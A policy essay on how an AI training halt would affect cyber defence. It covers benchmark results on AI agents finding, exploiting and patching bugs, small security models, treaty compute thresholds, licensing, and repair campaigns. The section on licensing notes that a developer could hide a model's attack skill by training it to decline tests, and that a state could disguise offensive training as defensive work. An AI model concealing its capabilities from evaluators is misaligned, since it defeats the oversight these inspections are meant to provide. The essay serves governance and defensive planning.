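A halt would forbid training models to translate code or write patches more reliably than current models do, unless its terms made an exception. Governments could license some training for defence. They could also set the limits high enough that small, specialised models need no permission. A licence makes sense only if developers can train a model for defence without making it much better at attack. Exempting small models helps only if they can do some of the work that the halted frontier models would have done for defenders.

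### Separating repair from attack

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored AI agents separately on finding, exploiting and patching bugs. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied the AI Cyber Challenge. The tests used 25 real open-source systems containing 40 bugs that had earned their finders rewards of $10 to $30,485, and each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

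To find a bug, an agent had to write an exploit that worked on the flawed version and failed on a patched one. To exploit a known bug, it got a full report and a specific goal. To patch one, it got a description of the bug but no exploit. The researchers then ran their own exploit against the patched program and checked that the program still worked.

In one of these systems, Lunary, users could delete other customers' projects because the code never checked who owned them. An attacker had to log in and delete another customer's project. The patch added one condition to one line. Exploiting the flaw and fixing it both depend on understanding the missing check.

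| Model | Harness | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| o3 | Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o4-mini | Codex | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | Researchers' own | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Researchers' own | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Researchers' own | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers' own | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
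| o3 | Researchers' own | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

The first three agents patched far more bugs than they exploited, but that gap may partly reflect the tools they ran in rather than a general advantage for repair over attack. o3 patched 90% of the bugs when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and only 35% in the researchers' plain harness. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools did better because they are built for editing code. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores in Codex, where o3 refused 14.1% of the time. Anyone who controls a model can change its harness, so neither effect would stop an attacker.

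In the plain harness, the models that were better at exploiting bugs also tended to be better at patching them. Claude led in both, while o3 came last in patching and joint last in exploiting. This fits premise 1, that the same capability serves attack and repair, but five models are too few to establish it. All five date from mid-2025 or earlier.

These were finished, general-purpose models, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model only to repair. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, tried this for one part of repair. The team had noticed that a patching agent often failed because it hadn't seen the relevant code. *ATLANTIS* reports that on one bug in the web server Nginx, the agent's patched program compiled in 5 of 20 attempts, and in 18 of 20 when the team supplied the definitions of two data structures.

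The team therefore used reinforcement learning to train a small version of Llama, with 3 billion parameters, to ask for the definitions a patch would need. The much larger GPT-4.1 then wrote the patch. A model that only looks up definitions is little use to an attacker, so developers can separate at least this part of repair from attack. But writing the patch was the harder part, and it still required a general model that could also help an attacker.

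### Patching without a triggering input

A stricter exemption might allow training on patches but forbid the model to produce inputs that trigger bugs. Evidence is mixed on how this would affect patch quality. The three AI Cyber Challenge teams that submitted some patches without a triggering input had the lowest patch accuracy and lost the most points for inaccuracy in the score breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, though other mistakes contributed.

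The *BountyBench* agents did well with only a written description, at least in the commercial coding tools, so a good bug report may be enough for writing a patch. Checking the patch is harder without an exploit, which the researchers had for every bug. Without exploits, a maker using the plain harness would have had no quick way to tell which patches were bad, and about half of them were.

An exemption could avoid this problem by letting other tools supply the inputs that trigger bugs. Fuzzers and existing models already produce more of these inputs than maintainers can handle. A new model could then learn to write and check patches without being trained to crash programs. It would still learn a lot about how bugs work, and nobody can predict how much that would improve its ability to attack.

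### What small security models can do

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on about 5.1 billion tokens of security text. On security tasks, it matches OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model almost nine times its size, according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026). Cisco also made a version that follows instructions, for "general-purpose cybersecurity dialogue". The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) says this version beats GPT-4o-mini at matching vulnerabilities to the type of mistake behind them.

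This could help a security analyst sort through reports, but it is not evidence that the model can find a new bug in a large program. GPT-4o-mini was also small and cheap even when it was new.

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to bug hunting. The researchers turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters, into a specialist. They gave two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, code samples already known to be safe or flawed. Each model tried each sample eight times, and the researchers kept the shortest reasoning that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, they wrote guidance on that type of bug and had the models try again, which gave about 30% more usable examples. They then trained the small model to reproduce this reasoning.

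On collections of code in Python, C, C++ and Java, the small model outscored both of its teachers, as well as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a harness that let it look up other functions, it searched each of five whole projects in under an hour. It found about as many bugs as the two commercial models and raised fewer false alarms. In one program, FreeRDP, Claude flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions checked, too many to be useful to an engineer. The small model later found 15 zero-days in popular software.

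These are impressive results for a model that runs on a single chip, but o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now far behind the frontier. Nie and colleagues also found that the small model missed some bugs that depended on distant parts of a program. Small models recovered some of the best-known bugs that Mythos Preview found, but in the first of those tests the researchers had already picked out the right function.

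VulnLLM-R only reports bugs and doesn't write exploits, so its training was about as close to pure defence as training for bug finding gets. But an attacker could still learn from its reports which function to look at and what kind of mistake to expect. Some of its training data also came from attack-like work, because the researchers ran inputs known to trigger bugs to work out which functions mattered.

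All of these developers started from existing models. Cisco and Team Atlanta built on Meta's models, while VulnLLM-R combines an Alibaba base model with training data from larger models, including examples from o3 of how to use the search tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a frontier model adapted for security work, so it is narrow only in purpose. During a halt, developers could keep adapting and copying the models they already had, but they would get no stronger ones to start from. VulnLLM-R's results suggest that the abilities of existing models are not a strict limit, since on a narrow task it outperformed the larger models it learned from.

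A shortage of specialised training data may limit these models more than computing power does. Cisco's developers report that such data is scarce, and Nie and colleagues found no large, reliable collections of bugs in Go, Rust or TypeScript.

### Comparing them with a treaty's limits

The most detailed test of whether a halt would catch these models is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. They propose three thresholds:

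- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from special exemptions.

The draft counts fine-tuning as training. It treats any new training of a model that predates the treaty as "post-training", so the 10²³ limit would apply to further training of Llama and Qwen. Only the new calculations count toward that limit, not those used to train the original model.

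A common estimate for the size of a training run is

*FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens*.

Cisco's run therefore took about 6 × 8 billion parameters × 5.1 billion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. VulnLLM-R had about 13,000 training examples of at most 32,000 tokens each, so one pass through the data covered at most about 420 million tokens.

| Training run | Tokens | New FLOP | Share of the 10²² threshold |
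|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.4% |
| VulnLLM-R, one pass | At most 415 million | At most 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2% |
| VulnLLM-R, ten passes | At most 4.15 billion | At most 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.7% |

Both models fall far below the level at which a developer would even have to report the training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips. At that speed, Cisco could have finished its training in about four hours.

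MIRI's limits are also the strictest of those in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of the proposals limit total training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Small security models would be legal under all four if only the new training counted toward the limit.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a different counting rule. A fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the original model, and a distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher. VulnLLM-R's total would then include DeepSeek-R1's training, which MIRI estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. VulnLLM-R would still be legal under Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷, but if a treaty combined his counting rule with MIRI's limit, its total would be at least about four times what is allowed. Negotiators could therefore ban most small security models through their choice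 of counting rule, perhaps without meaning to.

A limit on hardware could also affect these models. MIRI's draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The security company Trend Micro trained its own Llama-based model on four machines with eight H200 chips each, according to *Primus* (2025). That is twice the limit, which applies however short the training run is. To comply, the company could train on fewer chips for longer or rent time in a monitored facility.

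Attackers would have the same freedom. A criminal could train a model the size of QwQ-32B without any oversight on about 50 billion tokens of hacking material, ten times as much as Cisco used. So the gap that lets small defensive models through would help whichever side has better data and more skilled developers.

### Limits on capability

A cyber trigger could cover a small model that a limit on computing would allow, depending on where governments set the trigger. A rule against training any model that can find zero-days would cover VulnLLM-R, which has found 15. A trigger set at OpenAI's "Critical" level would not, because VulnLLM-R doesn't write exploits.

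Governments would also have to decide whether to test the model alone or inside a harness. VulnLLM-R found those bugs with a harness, software that chose which functions to examine and fetched the surrounding code. A developer could pass a test of the model alone and add the harness afterwards.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A government could combine the two approaches by letting small runs start freely and testing the finished models. But it would have trouble finding those models, because developers wouldn't have to report the runs.

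### What a licence could allow

A more capable repair model would probably exceed the threshold for approval, and might exceed the upper limit. MIRI's draft treaty could still allow such a model, because its technical body could approve exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". The list does not name cyber defence, and the United States and China could each veto an exemption.

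Suppose a group of hospital suppliers, including the maker of the X-ray program, wants to train a model whose patches an engineer could trust after a quick look. The suppliers would apply to a national regulator, which would check that existing models couldn't do the job. The treaty's technical body would then approve or reject the licence, so no country could exempt its own projects.

The licence would list permitted tasks, because people can claim a defensive purpose for almost any hacking research. The suppliers could train the model to find the cause of a known bug, write a patch, test other models' patches and translate old code into Rust. They could not reward it for finding new bugs, turning a crash into control of a computer or avoiding detection.

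Inspectors would need to see the training data, which could reveal unpatched bugs to a rival state. MIRI's draft only partly prevents this. Under the draft, developers would give the technical body supervised access to all their code and data, and inspectors could not carry any of it away, but an inspector could still remember a serious bug in a hospital system. The suppliers should therefore train only on planted bugs and on old ones that users have had time to patch. This would leave out some useful examples, but a rival state would learn nothing it could use against up-to-date systems.

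The inspectors would also test the model's attack skills before, during and after training, always in the same harness. They would need a large test to notice a small change. For a model that succeeds about half the time, the typical random error in its score is

*√(0.25 ÷ number of bugs)*.

The inspectors would have to switch off refusals and briefly train a copy of the model to attack, since a developer could otherwise hide a skill by teaching the model to decline. If the attack score rose by more than an agreed amount, training would stop. With BountyBench's 40 bugs, the standard error of the score is about 8 percentage points, so an increase of 5 points could easily be luck. With ExploitGym's 898 bugs, it is 1.7 points, so an increase of 5 would probably be real.

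The model's parameters would stay in a monitored data centre. Suppliers would send in their code and bug reports and get patches back. Publishing the model would help small projects more, but anyone could then retrain it for attack. Keeping it in one place makes it a target for thieves and requires suppliers to trust the data centre with their code.

The licence might last a year, or until the suppliers had used an agreed amount of computing. To train the model further, they would have to apply again and show that engineers were accepting the patches and users were installing them. The suppliers could keep using the finished model after the licence expired unless it failed a test, since withdrawing a working repair tool for that reason alone would be wasteful.

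### If a state calls its hacking research defensive

A state could apply for a licence to train a model that protects its power grid, then use the project to train a hacking model. Its excuses would be plausible because defenders write exploits too. Licensing a list of permitted tasks would make this harder than accepting a promise about the model's purpose, because inspectors can check whether training rewards the model for patching systems or for breaking into them.

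Inspectors might still miss some cheating. Training a model to write better patches could also make it better at attack in ways that their tests don't measure. A state could copy the model's parameters and continue the training elsewhere. A licence would also let the state keep a team of experts and a supply of security data, which would be useful if it decided to leave the treaty.

If the model found new bugs while testing patches, the state could keep them for its spies. The licence could require the state to record a hash of every new bug, as Anthropic does with its bug reports, and to tell the software's maker within 30 days. Inspectors could compare these records with the model's logs. This wouldn't work if the state secretly ran a stolen copy of the model, but that would break the treaty with or without the licence.

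A state that wanted to cheat might not bother to apply for a licence. It could secretly train small models below the threshold or build a data centre hidden from inspectors. A licence makes cheating somewhat easier by giving large projects legal cover, so the case for granting one depends on how much better the licensed model's patches would be. The risk might be justified if the patches saved volunteers months of checking, but it would not be if the model were only slightly better at finding bugs.

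The veto, however, would let China block an American project to protect hospitals even if the inspectors found nothing wrong, and the United States could do the same to China. Countries might trade approvals, which would give the two largest powers their exemptions and leave smaller states with none. A treaty could lessen this by requiring licensed models to serve defenders in every member country, though governments would hesitate to send sensitive code abroad.

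### Whether a ban would drive defenders away

A halt without exemptions might push security researchers to move to countries outside it, or to rely on models from those countries, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July break-in.

This objection is strongest if one country halts alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company around six months to catch up. After that, an American security firm could get a better model by switching supplier. Switching would be harder under the treaty they propose, because members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out.

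The objection is also weaker because much of the work would remain legal. Under MIRI's limits, Cisco could repeat its training run on 40 times as much text without seeking permission. With inspectors' approval, a company could train a new model the size of VulnLLM-R from scratch on more than 20 trillion tokens. The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general AI, but its stated aim is to leave narrow, beneficial models alone. If the restrictions were that narrow, researchers who build small specialized models or better harnesses would have little reason to leave.

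People who work on frontier models are the most likely to leave, and a licence would let some of them continue legally. It would not satisfy a company that wants to sell the most capable general model. Scher and colleagues would accept that loss. They argue that defence may eventually win, but that AI systems capable of attacking critical infrastructure will probably arrive before anyone has finished securing it. A licensed repair model could shorten that dangerous period, but only if it reached the hospitals' suppliers before a comparable attack model reached criminals.

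## Fixing critical software before a halt begins

The hospitals' suppliers could start repairs with the models they already have instead of waiting for a licensed one. Governments could fund this work on a large scale, with AI helping engineers find and patch bugs in the software that most people depend on. They could halt training after the repairs were done, or halt it immediately and make the repairs during the halt.

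### Repair first or halt first

If the campaign to fix critical software comes before the halt, training continues in the meantime, and stronger models keep finding more bugs to fix. Suppose today's models can find 600 bugs in a group of critical programs, engineers fix 75 a month, and every four months a new model finds 200 more.

| After one year | Repair first | Halt first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 900 | 600 |
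| Known but not fixed | 300 | 0 |
| Beyond the reach of defenders' models | 0 | 600 |

These invented numbers show the trade-off. Repairing first leaves fewer bugs in the software. Halting first lets the engineers finish their list after eight months and move on to other programs, but they never learn about the other 600 bugs.

If everyone obeyed an immediate halt, few attackers would find those 600 bugs either. Repairing software first would let attackers benefit from the extra year of training too. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year, so by the end of the campaign criminals could probably download a model as good as the first of the three new ones and keep it throughout the halt. But if a state secretly trained a better model after an immediate halt, it would have 600 bugs that nobody else could find. After a year of repairs, it would have 300, and defenders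 would already be working on all of them.

Repairing first also makes it tempting to postpone the halt. In the example, the engineers still have 300 bugs to fix after a year, and each new model gives AI companies another reason to ask for more time. Developers who expect a halt might also rush to finish their largest models before it starts. An immediate halt instead makes it tempting to declare the repairs finished and resume training. OpenAI's September 2026 pause ended in much the same way after 11 days.

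Governments can avoid part of this choice by paying for repairs while they negotiate an international halt. The negotiations would take months or years, but the funding could start immediately, and repairs made during the negotiations would not delay the halt.

### Campaigns that already exist

Several organisations run or recommend repair campaigns, though not to prepare for a halt. CSIS wants everyone who uses business software to strengthen their defences "ideally in the next few months", before comparable models from rival countries become widely available. It asks the US Congress to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also supports a 30-day government review of new models before release, but would require a strong justification for any longer delay.

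According to the government technology magazine FedTech, Cisco supports staged access, in which defenders get a powerful hacking model first and repair what they can before similar models spread. This approach puts repairs first at each release without halting training. Anthropic used staged access for Mythos Preview.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for receiving and patching vulnerabilities (White House, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the executive order behind Gold Eagle gives it tasks including preventing duplicate scans, confirming bugs, deciding which to fix first and distributing patches. It is supposed to do this with the government's existing powers and resources.

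Patch the Planet, which OpenAI and Trail of Bits started in June, comes closest to a repair campaign. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers first ask a project's maintainers where they want help. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's strongest security models, check every finding by hand, and write patches and tests. The maintainers decide what to accept.

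Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, pays for security work in open-source projects. Since May 2026 it has also paid for "security engineers in residence", who work inside the communities behind Rust, PHP, FreeBSD and other widely used software. GitHub and Microsoft have run a smaller pilot. Wolf and Cochran describe it as turning thousands of raw AI findings into a short list of checked, private reports (*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

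| Programme | Resources | Target | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, to early November 2026 | A week of an engineer's time per project; no published budget | 72 codebases | 2,055 issues reported, 472 patches accepted |
| Alpha-Omega grants, 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 projects | More than 60 audits and other engagements |
| Alpha-Omega resident engineers, 2026 | 26 engineers | 11 software communities | About 7,300 findings checked or fixed in six months (projected) |
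| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, 2026 | Not stated | 6 projects | 99 checked reports |

Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the issues on Trail of Bits' tally, about twice the share of Anthropic's reports that had a known patch. This is some evidence that supplying engineers and patches along with the reports helps. But these projects had asked for help, and the tally may include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Another 1,376 issues still had no patch. At the average rate so far, roughly 100 accepted patches a month, fixing the remaining issues would take well over a year.

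The Alpha-Omega figure of 7,300 is less certain. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* explains that the figure is extrapolated from two-week surveys of the engineers and includes findings that they only checked or sorted.

### Choosing the software

A campaign could rank programs by how many machines each week of work would protect:

*machines protected per week = machines running the program × share that will install the fix ÷ weeks of work*

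A compression library and a router's software might each run on 10 million machines and need four weeks of work. If 80% of the library's users install the fix, the campaign protects 2 million machines for each week of work. If only 5% of the router's owners install theirs, it protects 125,000. The formula counts every machine equally, so organisers would have to give extra weight to programs whose failure could kill people, such as the X-ray program.

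Patch the Planet relies on maintainers to apply to the program. This ensures that somebody wants the patches, but it may miss a neglected library whose only maintainer no longer reads email. The Rust Foundation's resident engineer instead built a database of Rust packages to decide which mattered most, then scanned more than 200 of the top ones.

### Paying for the repairs

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from seven AI and technology companies and divisions for open-source security. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) manage the money. OpenSSF (2026) reports that Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 projects in 2025, an average of about $414,000 each. At that rate the new money would cover about 30 projects. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser hopes to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands" of projects, which would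 take much more money or much cheaper help.

Money doesn't immediately produce patches, either. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said that grant funding alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for open-source security teams. They need people who can judge the reports. Drupal, a system for running websites, used Alpha-Omega's money to add part-time engineers to its volunteer security team. After six weeks, the bottleneck was review more than discovery, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative* (2026). Drupal later published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months.

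Good bug reports can help volunteers fix software much faster. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving a group of private reports. A little preparation also helps. False alarms fell sharply in another Python library because the models could check their findings against documentation of what the project does and doesn't try to protect against.

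A halt could last for years, but Alpha-Omega has renewed its engineers' six-month contracts for only another six months, and Patch the Planet gives selected maintainers only six months of free access to ChatGPT Pro. The foundation behind the Erlang and Elixir programming languages, where catalogued vulnerabilities rose from one in January to 80 in August, already says its work needs sustained funding. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a similar warning from authors writing for the computing society ACM, who argue that AI coding tools add to maintainers' review work while many projects have no reliable money for upkeep.

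### Releasing and installing the patches

A successful campaign would produce a flood of patches. Cisco's Wenger told FedTech he expects many suppliers to publish updates at the same time, leaving hospitals and utilities to decide which to install first. Severity ratings may not help them much, because AI models can combine several minor bugs into a serious attack.

Makers could reduce the burden by releasing patches in batches. If a maker finishes 30 patches a month and releases them together, a hospital has to test one update instead of 30. But each finished patch then waits about two weeks on average, and somebody else may find the bug in the meantime. OpenSSH's developers chose to release more often for this reason. A campaign could use monthly batches for most bugs, stagger the dates so makers don't all publish on the same day, and release a fix immediately if attackers already know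 about the bug.

The campaign would also have to pay for installing the patches. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that AI companies can find bugs and write patches, but that it is harder to make sure the patches work and deploy them without breaking anything. This is hardest for power and water companies, which are short of staff and run fragile systems around the clock. Ji and Lohn want the government to take charge of this work.

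Governments can remove some obstacles. Wenger complains that a supplier of online services to US agencies may have to repeat a whole security authorisation just to close a vulnerability. CSIS wants the government to set security requirements for software and, six months later, apply them to everything it and its contractors buy.

So far there is little sign that the new efforts have shortened the delays. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and Université Grenoble Alpes, examined ten years of public records. It found that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. Keeping the same pace with twice as many bugs is an achievement. However, public records mostly cover bugs that somebody has dealt with, so they may miss reports that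 are still waiting.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

Organisers also need to know when to move engineers to another program. They could borrow a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have a mark. With two independent searches for bugs, the formula is

*estimated total = found by the first search × found by the second ÷ found by both*

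Suppose the first search found 200 bugs and the second found 150, with 60 in common. The second search found 30% of the first search's bugs (60 of 200). If it also found 30% of all the bugs, the total is 150 / 0.30 = 500. Together, the two searches found 290 different bugs (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 remain undiscovered.

This works only if each search is no more likely to find bugs that the other found than bugs that the other missed. Two similar models break this rule because they tend to notice the same bugs. If they had 120 finds in common instead of 60, the estimate would drop to 250. Organisers would think that only 20 bugs remained, when there were really 270. Such overlap is common. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the Linux project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools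 kept reporting the same bugs (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

Even two unrelated searches overlap too much for the formula to be accurate when some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, which each search has a 90% chance of finding, and 400 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each search finds 130 bugs, and 85 of them are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 199 bugs instead of 500.

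The estimate leaves out bugs that only a stronger model could find, because they don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula. Organisers can therefore use capture-recapture to estimate how much work remains for today's models, but not how safe the program would be if an attacker trained a better one.

False alarms push the estimate up. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran models five times on the same JavaScript code. Of the known bugs that the models found, 85% turned up in all five runs, compared with only 14% of their other reports. Some of those other reports may be real bugs. But if each search included 100 false alarms and none matched, the estimate of 500 would rise to 300 × 250 / 60 = 1,250. Engineers should therefore confirm bugs before counting them, and use search methods that are as different as possible, such as a fuzzer and a model that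 reads code.

Defenders also need to check that a tool reporting no bugs has examined all the code and shown everything it found. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a harness called deepsec that compares new findings with old ones by type and title. If an engineer has marked a bug as fixed and a later change brings it back, deepsec treats the new finding as a duplicate and leaves it out of the results. Another tool, OpenAnt, has a setting that limits how much code it analyses, and it skips the rest without a warning.

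### Whether bugs run out

A repair campaign makes most sense if programs contain a limited number of bugs that engineers can work through. The best-known evidence for this comes from Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, who studied 15 releases of the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years. They tracked vulnerabilities that were already present in the earliest release. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), they found that people reported these bugs at a falling rate, but the median one had survived for at least 2.6 years. Eric Rescorla, the sceptic about bug hunting, found that reports for two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, kept arriving at a roughly steady rate.

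A falling rate of bug discovery can mean that few bugs remain or that people have found most of what their methods can find. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old bug in OpenBSD that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine, which is evidence for the second explanation. The study by NIST and Grenoble suggests that this is part of a wider pattern. Reports of severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used code became several times more frequent in 2026.

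Repeated scans with one model show diminishing returns. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten scans of an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini. The model judged the same 8,115 suspicious pieces of code each time and gave 93.1% of them the same verdict in all ten runs. Later scans added fewer and fewer findings, and the researchers caution that more findings do not necessarily mean proportionally more real vulnerabilities.

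A single scan still misses too many bugs. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could find real bugs that AI had already discovered. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug at all, it missed that bug in at least one of four identical scans. Snyk's known bugs turned up much more consistently, perhaps because they were easier bugs that a conventional scanner had already found. The cheaper models found many of the bugs in JavaScript and PHP applications but had more trouble with large C programs, so a campaign might save its strongest models for those.

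A different method can find more bugs in code that people have already searched repeatedly. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that Patch the Planet found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, after a professional audit the year before and many AI scans by other people. This account comes from Patch the Planet's own website, which probably features mostly positive feedback.

### New bugs and the date of the halt

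Programmers would keep adding bugs throughout the campaign and the halt, often with help from AI. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its coding work. *X.js* (2026) examined security advisories for packages that run on Node.js. In 2026, 45% of them (125 of 278) concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year up to 2024. Among AI agents and tools, such advisories typically came only 11 days apart. AI-written code may be partly responsible for the increase, but AI-assisted bug hunting may also be uncovering flaws that were already there.

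If a program gains 30 new bugs a month and each remains open for three months before users install the fix, about 90 bugs are open at any time, however thoroughly engineers have cleaned the old code. Cutting the delay to a week reduces that number to about seven. A software maker can shorten the delay by scanning new code as programmers write it. OpenAI reported five exploitable bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and three of them were only days old when developers fixed them.

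A government that promised to halt training once critical software was free of known bugs would therefore probably never halt it. It could instead set a date for the halt in advance and spend the time until then fixing the programs at the top of the ranking. Capture-recapture estimates could help engineers decide which program to repair next, but they are too easy to distort to be the basis for when the halt begins. After that date, the engineers would still need money and access to existing models, because programmers would still be introducing new bugs.
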